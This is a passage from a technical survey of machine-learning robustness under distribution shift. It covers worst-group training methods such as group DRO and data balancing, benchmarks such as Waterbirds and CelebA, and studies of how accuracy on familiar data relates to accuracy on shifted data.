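They applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. A linear model predicted doses about as well as more complex models, even for the worst 5% of patients. But for all the models, the loss on small subpopulations was as much as six times the average.

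A second experiment compared four networks that classify land use in satellite images. All four were 59% to 61% accurate on images from before 2014. A network trained with a form of IRM had the lowest average loss, while one built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, had the lowest estimated worst-subpopulation loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On the images from Africa, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. It is encouraging that the estimate identified the best network without any of the later images, but Li and colleagues had included CLIP because earlier work had already found it robust.

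### Estimating accuracy without labels

New data often arrive without labels, so developers may want to estimate a classifier's accuracy from the inputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can do this in all cases. Even if developers know the old distribution and the distribution of the new inputs exactly, they can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift fixes the label probabilities for the new inputs.

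Suppose 20% of patients at the old hospital are ill, and a laboratory test is right for 90% of ill and 90% of healthy patients. The classifier predicts illness whenever the test is positive, which happens for 26% of patients there. At a new hospital, half of the tests are positive.

- Under covariate shift, a positive result still means a 69% chance of illness and a negative result a 97% chance of health. The classifier's accuracy is 83%.
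- Under label shift, illness is more common, but the test is still right for 90% of ill and 90% of healthy patients. Half of the patients are now ill, and the accuracy is 90%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no method can give the right answer in both.

A method may still work for the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a classifier's error on new data. If the classifier has a 10% error on the old data, ATC finds the confidence level below which 10% of its predictions on that data fall. If 25% of its predictions on the new data fall below the same level, ATC estimates the new error as 25%. In their experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

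It fails when a classifier is confidently wrong, which spurious features can easily cause. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They scored each method's ranking of the models from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect). The table shows three of the methods. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same answer, and COT compares the predicted labels on the new data with the true labels on the old.

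| Test data | ATC | Agreement | COT | Methods above 0.7, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Blond men in photographs of celebrities | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Ill women in chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

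The last three rows are groups tied to spurious features. In the celebrity photographs, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so a network can classify a blond man as not blond with high confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested five of the methods on single categories of a dataset without such strong spurious correlations, and the average ranking score was between 0.64 and 0.79, so the problem is not small group size in itself.

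Another probable reason for COT's strongly negative scores is that everyone in these three groups has the same true label. A better classifier predicts that label more often, so its predictions move further from the mix of labels in the old data, and COT's estimate of its error rises. Sampling noise also affects the comparison, since the group of blond men contains only 180 test images, but noise alone would not reverse a ranking almost completely.

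### Certificates based on distance

Another kind of certificate covers every distribution within a stated distance of the test data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the examples in one must move to turn it into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius δ around a distribution contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance δ of it.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) certifies the gap between two groups, such as the difference in the share of ill patients that a classifier detects. In the strictest version of the paper's distance measure, no patient's inputs may move by more than δ. If an alarm sounds above a blood pressure of 140 and δ is 5, the certificate covers a new monitor that reads up to 5 units too high or too low, even if it does so for only one of the groups.

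The certificate does not limit the error itself. A classifier that misses 40% of ill patients in both groups has a gap of zero. The ball also excludes some ordinary shifts. Ehyaei and colleagues give any change to a patient's group or label an infinite distance, so every distribution in the ball keeps the original proportions of groups and labels. A hospital with even a slightly larger share of elderly patients is outside the ball. This change alone would not alter the gap in detection rates, because each rate is an average over the ill patients in one group. A change in how common illness is within a group can alter other gaps, such as the difference between groups in the share of patients who set off an alarm.

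Small groups are hard to certify. In the simplest form of the bound, the largest possible gap is the present gap plus

(share of all patients within δ of the decision boundary) / (share of all patients in the smaller group compared).

If 1% of patients are that close to the boundary, the bound allows for all of them being ill members of the smaller group. The second term is therefore 5 points if such members make up 20% of all patients, and 50 points if they make up 2%.

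The radius also has to cover sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the worst gap in a ball around the sample is at least as large as the true gap in the population. Covering a later shift as well requires a larger radius. In their experiment with 10,000 classifiers for loan applications, the certified gap usually exceeded the true one. However, they measured the "true" gap on the full dataset from which they had drawn the samples, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error but not against a new source of data.

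A test set cannot show how far the next hospital's data will shift. Unlabelled records from that hospital can sometimes prove that it is outside the ball of distributions the guarantee covers. Confirming that it is inside requires the group and label of each patient, and with those the buyer could measure the gap directly.

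## Experiments with training methods that target the worst group

Since 2019, researchers have tried many ways to train neural networks that do well on their worst group. They have mostly compared these methods on four datasets, each with a known spurious feature, or shortcut, that fails for a few groups.

### Four test beds

Sagawa and colleagues set up three of the four datasets. They made Waterbirds, which contains bird photographs with pasted backgrounds. For the existing datasets CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences), they only chose an attribute that correlates with the label. The fourth, CivilComments, contains comments from online forums. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* divides these comments by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as female, black or Muslim. In all four datasets, each combination of label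 and attribute is a group.

| Test bed | Label to predict | Attribute | Training examples | Rarest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word or none | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |
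| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions an identity or not | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention none |

The shortcuts differ in strength. In Waterbirds, the background matches the label in 95% of training images. In MultiNLI, 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

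In each case, someone knew about the shortcut before training began and labelled the examples accordingly. The datasets can therefore test whether a method makes a network rely less on a known shortcut, but not whether it would protect a group that nobody has thought of. Every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, so success on these datasets is not evidence about new domains either.

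### Group DRO and networks that fit everything

Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training, much like the reweighting game for known domains, but it updates them after every small batch of examples. Sagawa and colleagues tried it on pretrained image and text networks and found that it made little difference with ordinary settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it.

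The reason is that these networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data. Under ordinary training, they labelled at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. When the loss is close to zero on every training example, so are the average loss and the worst group's loss, so minimising one also minimises the other. The network still fails on new blond men because what it memorised about the 1,387 in the training set doesn't carry over to others.

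Regularisation is any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used two kinds. One was a penalty on large parameter values, 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual, and the other was stopping training early. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Test bed | Regularisation | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
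|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
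| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

A regularised network can't fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images, because that group's 56 images hardly affect the average loss over all 4,795. Group DRO correctly classified 97.5% of them. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to the test set.

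The explanation doesn't account for group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds with ordinary regularisation. The gain appeared even though both methods fitted the training data perfectly and the paper describes the unregularised results as showing no improvement. Many different networks fit the same data, and the group weights may affect which one training reaches.

Regularisation lowered ERM's accuracy on the rare groups of the two image datasets, so comparing ERM and group DRO at the same setting exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ERM and 91.4% with group DRO on Waterbirds, 47.8% and 88.9% on CelebA, and 66.4% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was lower with group DRO, by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points respectively.

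A further adjustment produced part of the Waterbirds gain. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the group's number of training examples and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

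A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from every group equally often. This nearly matched group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) and came within six points on CelebA (83.3%), but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ERM. For convex losses, some fixed weighting of the groups always does as well as group DRO, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

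### Training twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive. A method from 2021 called Just Train Twice tries to do without them:

1. Train a network by ERM for a short time, so that it learns mainly the shortcut.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. Many of them should be examples for which the shortcut fails.
3. Train a new network on the full data, with each of these examples repeated many times.

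If the first network misclassified all 56 images of waterbirds on land and the developer repeated each one 100 times, they would count as 5,600 images, more than the largest group contains.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that the method's worst-group accuracy is 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's by 8.0 points on Waterbirds and 6.8 points on CelebA.

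These gains mostly disappeared when *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* repeated the comparison with more careful tuning. For each method and dataset, the paper tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each five times and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Just Train Twice did no better on Waterbirds, slightly worse on CelebA and clearly better only on CivilComments, so much of its apparent gain had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

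### Throwing data away

The same experiments included an even simpler method, discarding examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795. The network trained on them reached 89.1% on its worst group, compared with 87.1% for group DRO with all the images. This difference is within the variation between runs.

Discarding data did worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, reaching 68.9% compared with 78.0%. Balancing the dataset's six groups means discarding about 96% of the sentence pairs to remove a shortcut present in only 7% of them. The remaining pairs are probably too few for a difficult language task.

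Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why linear classifiers can be an exception to learning theory's normal prediction that more data helps. If a straight boundary can separate the training examples by class, long training with the usual loss leads towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. That boundary depends only on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample usually contains examples that are more extreme.

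Suppose two classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −4 and +4, and the best boundary is at 0. With 10,000 examples of the lower class, the highest is typically about 3.9 above the mean, at −0.1. With 100 examples of the upper class, the lowest is typically 2.5 below the mean, at 1.5. The boundary halfway between these two examples is at about 0.7, which is too close to the small class and makes the error on that class about 14 times as high as with a boundary at 0. Discarding 9,900 examples of the large class moves the boundary back to around 0. If the classes had uniform distributions, which have no tails, the extremes would be almost the same for 100 examples as for 10,000, and discarding data would not help.

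When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the decision boundary tilts instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if the most extreme points of the large groups lie far enough beyond those of the small groups, the trained classifier approaches one that uses the spurious feature and would be ideal if the small groups did not exist.

The theory also suggests why reweighting needs regularisation but discarding data does not. Giving an example more weight does not move it, so the boundary farthest from all the examples stays where it is. Removing examples can change which ones are nearest, and so move the boundary. The neural networks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* behaved similarly. Without early stopping or strong penalties, their average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 12.0 points for group reweighting,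 10.3 for group DRO and only 1.5 for discarding data.

These results can help a developer decide which groups to collect more data from. The balanced version of Waterbirds has equal numbers of photographs from each group, so each new photograph of a waterbird on land allows it to include one more from each of the three larger groups, while another landbird on land adds nothing. In the linear theory, extra examples from a large group can even do harm. But a developer who looked only at group sizes could collect the wrong data. In MultiNLI, the rarest group is entailments with a negation word, yet standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with one. It therefore makes sense to measure each group's accuracy on held-out data as well.

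### Retraining only the last layer

The layers of a neural network before the last one turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on these features. Last-layer retraining assumes that ERM already produces useful features, such as the shape of a bird, and that the last layer merely gives too much weight to others, such as the background. The developer trains the whole network by ERM, then retrains only the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

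In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. They then compressed the 2,048 features into four combinations and still got 89% and 83%. The information needed to recognise the rare groups was therefore already in the features, at least for these two datasets. Judging by the figures that Jo and colleagues list, the method lowers average accuracy only slightly on Waterbirds, from 97.3% with ERM to 97.0%, but lowers it more on CelebA, from 94.9% to 90.6%.

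The balanced set can contain only as many examples per group as the rarest group has. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that with a strong shortcut and little data, this may leave too few examples to represent each group.

### Group labels matter most for choosing the model

Even methods that train without group labels usually need them to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, because the network with the best average accuracy on validation data may do badly on the worst group. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* measures this effect. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are means over the four datasets, first with the network chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then with it chosen by average accuracy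 on the same data.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean, chosen by worst group | Mean, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
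| Discarding data to balance groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

ERM with group labels only in the validation data reached 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels only in the training data reached 65.6%. A developer who can label only one of the two sets should therefore label the validation set, which is usually much smaller. Adding group labels to the training data as well raised the best mean from 76.2% to 80.5%, and most of that gain came from MultiNLI.

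The study reports only worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't show how these choices affect average accuracy. It also uses validation sets with a reasonable number of examples from the rare groups. With few such examples, the choice of network becomes unreliable because any score on a small group is unreliable. Delzer and Bender found this a serious obstacle in their experiments.

### Whether the benchmarks measure what they claim to

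Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that a method that does well on one of these datasets often does not do well on others, which suggests that the datasets do not all measure resistance to shortcuts. In published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts.

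They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as other benchmarks where the shortcut matters about equally.

One experiment measured how much a shortcut matters by comparing a network trained by ERM with one trained on reweighted groups. Each network assigns a probability to the true labels of the worst test group, and K is the logarithm of the ratio of the reweighted network's probability to the ERM network's. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. A copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, made as a check, also had a K of 1.32.

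ImageNetBG, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds, failed all three requirements. The accuracies of its groups under ERM had a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, so it hardly has a worst group. MultiNLI met the first two requirements but failed the third. This result is less certain, because Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between image and text networks, and most of the other benchmarks consist of images. It still fits other evidence that the negation shortcut in MultiNLI differs from the shortcut in Waterbirds, since upweighting and discarding data both worked poorly on MultiNLI.

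For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of the eight datasets they tested, this beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks, but never by more than 2.3 points. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it relies on an outside annotator's judgement of whether each person is male or female.

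The Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Before the correction, the five methods they compared that use group labels all had worst-group accuracies between 89.2% and 90.8%, so the labelling mistakes had a larger effect than the choice among these methods.

### When the rare group itself changes

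The mixture argument works only if each group's own distribution stays the same. Jo and colleagues tested a case where it changes, using a version of CelebA in which none of the blond men in the training data wear glasses but all of those in the test data do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the usual data to 59.8%, and that of last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men make up less than 1% of the data.

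Their own method extends group DRO. During training, it shifts each example's features a limited distance in the direction that increases the loss, and the network has to classify the shifted features correctly. The maximum distance is proportional to 1/√n for a group with n examples, so in Waterbirds it is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The method reached 72.1% on the blond men with glasses, 12 points better than group DRO but 18 points below its own result on the usual data.

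### A separate head for each group

A single last layer may not suit every group. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, therefore give each group or domain its own last layer, or head, on top of shared features. With m groups there are m² combinations of a head and a group. Writing R_ij for the loss of head i on group j, training minimises

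Σ_i R_ii + γ · max_{i,j} R_ij.

The first term trains each head to do well on its own group, and the second limits its errors on examples from other groups. The constant γ sets the balance between the two terms. The network isn't given an example's group at test time, so it averages the outputs of all the heads.

Worst-group accuracy was 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.7% and 84.1% for group DRO. Average accuracy was 1.5 and 1.9 points lower, respectively. Over eight datasets, mean worst-group accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 67.4% for group DRO, but this was only 0.2 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. Group DRO with several heads reached 67.8%, so the extra heads alone explain little of the gain over group DRO. The average of several linear heads is itself a linear head, so with linear heads the finished classifier is no more flexible than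 an ordinary one, and the improvement would have to come from how training shapes the features and the heads.

Jeong and colleagues also tested their method on new domains. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for group DRO. ERM was right 70.8% of the time without pretraining and 84.2% when it started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Pretraining thus raised ERM's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, leaving it 3.6 points below the new method. On photographs of wildlife from new camera locations, the new method scored 31.5 and pretrained ERM scored 31.0.

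### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many tables. It classifies a new row by comparing it with a table of labelled examples, giving more attention to some than to others. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, found that such models have the same weakness as older classifiers. In one simulation, two of the four groups together made up only 10% of the data. When TabPFN classified a row from one of these minority groups, it typically gave only 23% of its attention to examples from the same group.

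Their remedy changes 8,320 parameters (about 0.016% of the model's total) that control how the model distributes its attention. They cluster similar training rows within each label and run group DRO with the clusters as groups, so neither training nor the choice of settings uses real group labels. In the simulation, the typical share of attention that a minority row gave to its own group rose to 56%. On five standard tables, mean worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, and mean accuracy over groups rose from 73.8% to 79.3%.

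That second figure gives every group equal weight, however rare, so it can rise while ordinary average accuracy falls. Because the groups are defined partly by the label, some of the gain may come from predicting the rarer label more often rather than from classifying different kinds of people more accurately.

The gains were smaller on census data about income, where mean worst-group accuracy within three US states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%. A developer without real group labels could not directly detect such a fall.

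### Repeating the experiments with scarce data

Most of these experiments use more examples of the rare groups than a hospital with an unknown shortcut in its data would have. Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting image classifiers when data was scarce and both the training and validation data contained a very strong shortcut. They started with networks that had already learned the shortcut and tried to correct them with group DRO, last-layer retraining and several newer methods based on explanations of the network's decisions.

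The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed too. For example, if changing only the background changes the prediction, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. This produces new examples for rare groups, even those that had none. Group DRO and last-layer retraining can't handle groups with no examples.

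The teacher would ideally be a human expert, but in experiments an unbiased network can take that role. The teacher supplies knowledge that the original data lack, so the method still needs outside information. Bender also helped to develop the method, so replication by another team would be useful.

Delzer and Bender also tested whether software could supply the missing group labels. The tool they used clusters images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. It had difficulty with complex features and with very small groups, where labels are needed most.

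## Average and worst-case accuracy across many models and datasets

The methods in the previous section target the worst group directly. Many developers instead try to raise average accuracy and hope that the worst group improves with it, but a high average guarantees little about a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the average error is 3%, the group's error can be as high as 60%, because 5% × 60% = 3%. Researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of models to test whether average and worst-group accuracy rise together in practice.

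### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution (its familiar accuracy) and on data from another distribution (its shifted accuracy), then plotted one against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

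| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A close reproduction of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | A close reproduction of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
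| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most relevant to worst-case accuracy, because its shifted score is the model's accuracy in its worst region. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it.

The lines are straight only on the probit scale, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The scale replaces each accuracy with the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. If every model's accuracy drops by 0.5 on this scale, a model with 90% familiar accuracy has 78% shifted accuracy, one with 95% has 87%, and one with 99% has 97%. The better models in this example lose fewer percentage points.

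Tissue slides were an exception. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a hospital absent from training ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Neither averaging over ten training runs nor pretraining removed this spread. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it a lot.

### Why the correlation can have either sign

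A rising line does not mean that the two datasets agree on the labels. Take the two hospitals that see the same patients and label 30% of them differently. Let u be the share of patients whom a classifier gets wrong at both hospitals, and p the share on whom it sides with hospital 2 against hospital 1. Its errors are

err_1 = u + p and err_2 = u + 30% − p.

Across any collection of classifiers, it follows that

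Cov(err_1, err_2) = Var(u) − Var(p).

The correlation is positive if the classifiers differ more in general competence (u) than in which hospital they follow (p). If u has a standard deviation of 10 points, p has one of 3 points, and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the errors is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. In a collection of uniformly good classifiers, where u has a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation is (1 − 9)/(1 + 9) = −0.8. The labels conflict equally in both collections, and no classifier in either has a worst-case error below 15%.

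The sign of the correlation between average and worst-case accuracy depends partly on which models the researcher includes. Models ranging from nearest-neighbour rules to the best networks differ greatly in overall quality, which makes a positive correlation more likely.

### Models that earlier comparisons left out

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, compared models that differ much less. They made 1,000 models by taking ten networks that others had trained on the tissue slides and retraining only the last layer of each, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to do worse at the new hospital, and the length of training explained most of the difference.

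Accuracy on familiar data varied little, so they also trained 24,000 last layers with a penalty that pushes layers trained together to rely on different features. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital now clearly rose and then fell as accuracy on familiar data increased.

This pattern is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models with ten passes of training and plotted all ten networks on one graph, the falling trend disappeared. The graph showed a vertical column of models with similar familiar accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. In the notation above, err_1 was nearly fixed, so only err_2 varied. Studies that keep only the models with the best familiar accuracy also hold err_1 nearly fixed, so they cannot find a trade-off even if there is one.

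Teney and colleagues tried five more datasets and found inverse correlations between in-distribution and shifted accuracy in four. One was Waterbirds, where the shifted score was worst-group accuracy. In another, the model had to sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, with training and test papers from different periods. They suggest that shifted accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy under mild shifts, shows no clear trend or falls under larger ones, and is uniformly low under the most severe, though they call this ordering informal.

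The inverse correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted tissue slides describes one family of models trained in one way, and is not inherent to the data from the two hospitals. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods beat all of their models on both kinds of data by building in knowledge about the task.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Label noise can turn a positive correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had made the region a spurious feature, and gave each training label a 50% chance of corruption. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher familiar accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. With clean labels the correlation was positive, even though the spurious feature was still there.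 It was also positive, but weaker, when early stopping or regularisation kept networks from fitting the noise.

A network can fit a wrong label only by using something that distinguishes the example from similar, correctly labeled ones. Features irrelevant to the task can serve this purpose, so the network gives small weights to many of them. These weights do little harm on data like the training data because their effects mostly cancel, but the effects can all point in the same direction when the data shift.

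Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and in the new data each feature is lower by 0.5 on average, with an independent standard deviation of 1. The classifier's score then falls by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so an example that had a score between 0 and 1 will almost certainly be reclassified as negative. With ten such features, the score falls by only 0.5 on average, and an example with a score of 1 usually keeps its label. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the probability that the label changes, which exceeds 99.9% in the 100-feature case.

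A larger dataset may not improve accuracy under distribution shift if some labels are wrong, because it also contains more wrong labels to memorise. At a noise rate of 5%, a dataset of 1,000 examples has 50 wrong labels and one of 100,000 has 5,000. In simulations with linear classifiers, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data. The satellite experiment used a noise rate of 50%, far higher than a careful developer would accept, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how often it matters.

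### Labelling shift in tabular data

In the WhyShift benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, with a total of more than 86,000 configurations, on census and traffic records with no artificial noise added. For 169 pairs of training and new domains where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, they divided each fall into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to labelling shift. Labelling shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of the pairs.

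The table gives their results for eight pairs. R² again refers to a straight line through the accuracies of all the configurations.

| Task | Training data and new data | Fall in accuracy, points | Share due to labelling shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income | California, South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
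| Taxi journeys | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger people, mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The two pairs dominated by covariate shift have the highest R². Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair so that covariate shift would dominate. Among the other six, the share of labelling shift is a poor predictor of how well a line fits. The taxi data have the largest share and the highest R² of the six, while the accident data have the smallest share and an R² close to zero.

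Labelling shift is probably rarer in image classification, because people usually label an image by looking at it, whereas a census record can lack relevant inputs, such as how well a person speaks English. The 87% may not hold for tabular data in general, since the pairs come from only five datasets, three of them from the US census. But it suggests that the straight-line trends found in photograph collections are a poor guide to hospital records or loan applications.

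### Falling lines inside rising ones

Even when models with higher accuracy on familiar data also do better on a shifted test set overall, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for subsets where this happens. They found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the test set. In one of their comparisons, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models for chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another.

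A search like this has the same weakness as a guarantee for every possible subset. Someone who picks examples because good models get them wrong will find that models with higher average accuracy do worse on those examples, just as the misclassified patients always form a group with 100% error. The finding matters because the examples in the subsets share recognisable features, so they could correspond to real groups.

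Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks cannot test whether removing spurious features helps. They derive conditions under which a shifted test set reveals whether a model relies on spurious features, and show that when those conditions hold, accuracy on the original and shifted distributions should not have a strong positive correlation across models. Most popular benchmarks do show such a correlation.

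This is convincing if the purpose of a benchmark is to compare methods for countering spurious features, but it doesn't settle how common harmful spurious features are. The rising line is good news for most users if the shifts in popular benchmarks resemble the ones they meet. It could also be an artefact of researchers happening to collect mild shifts, and we can't tell which by counting benchmarks.

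### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

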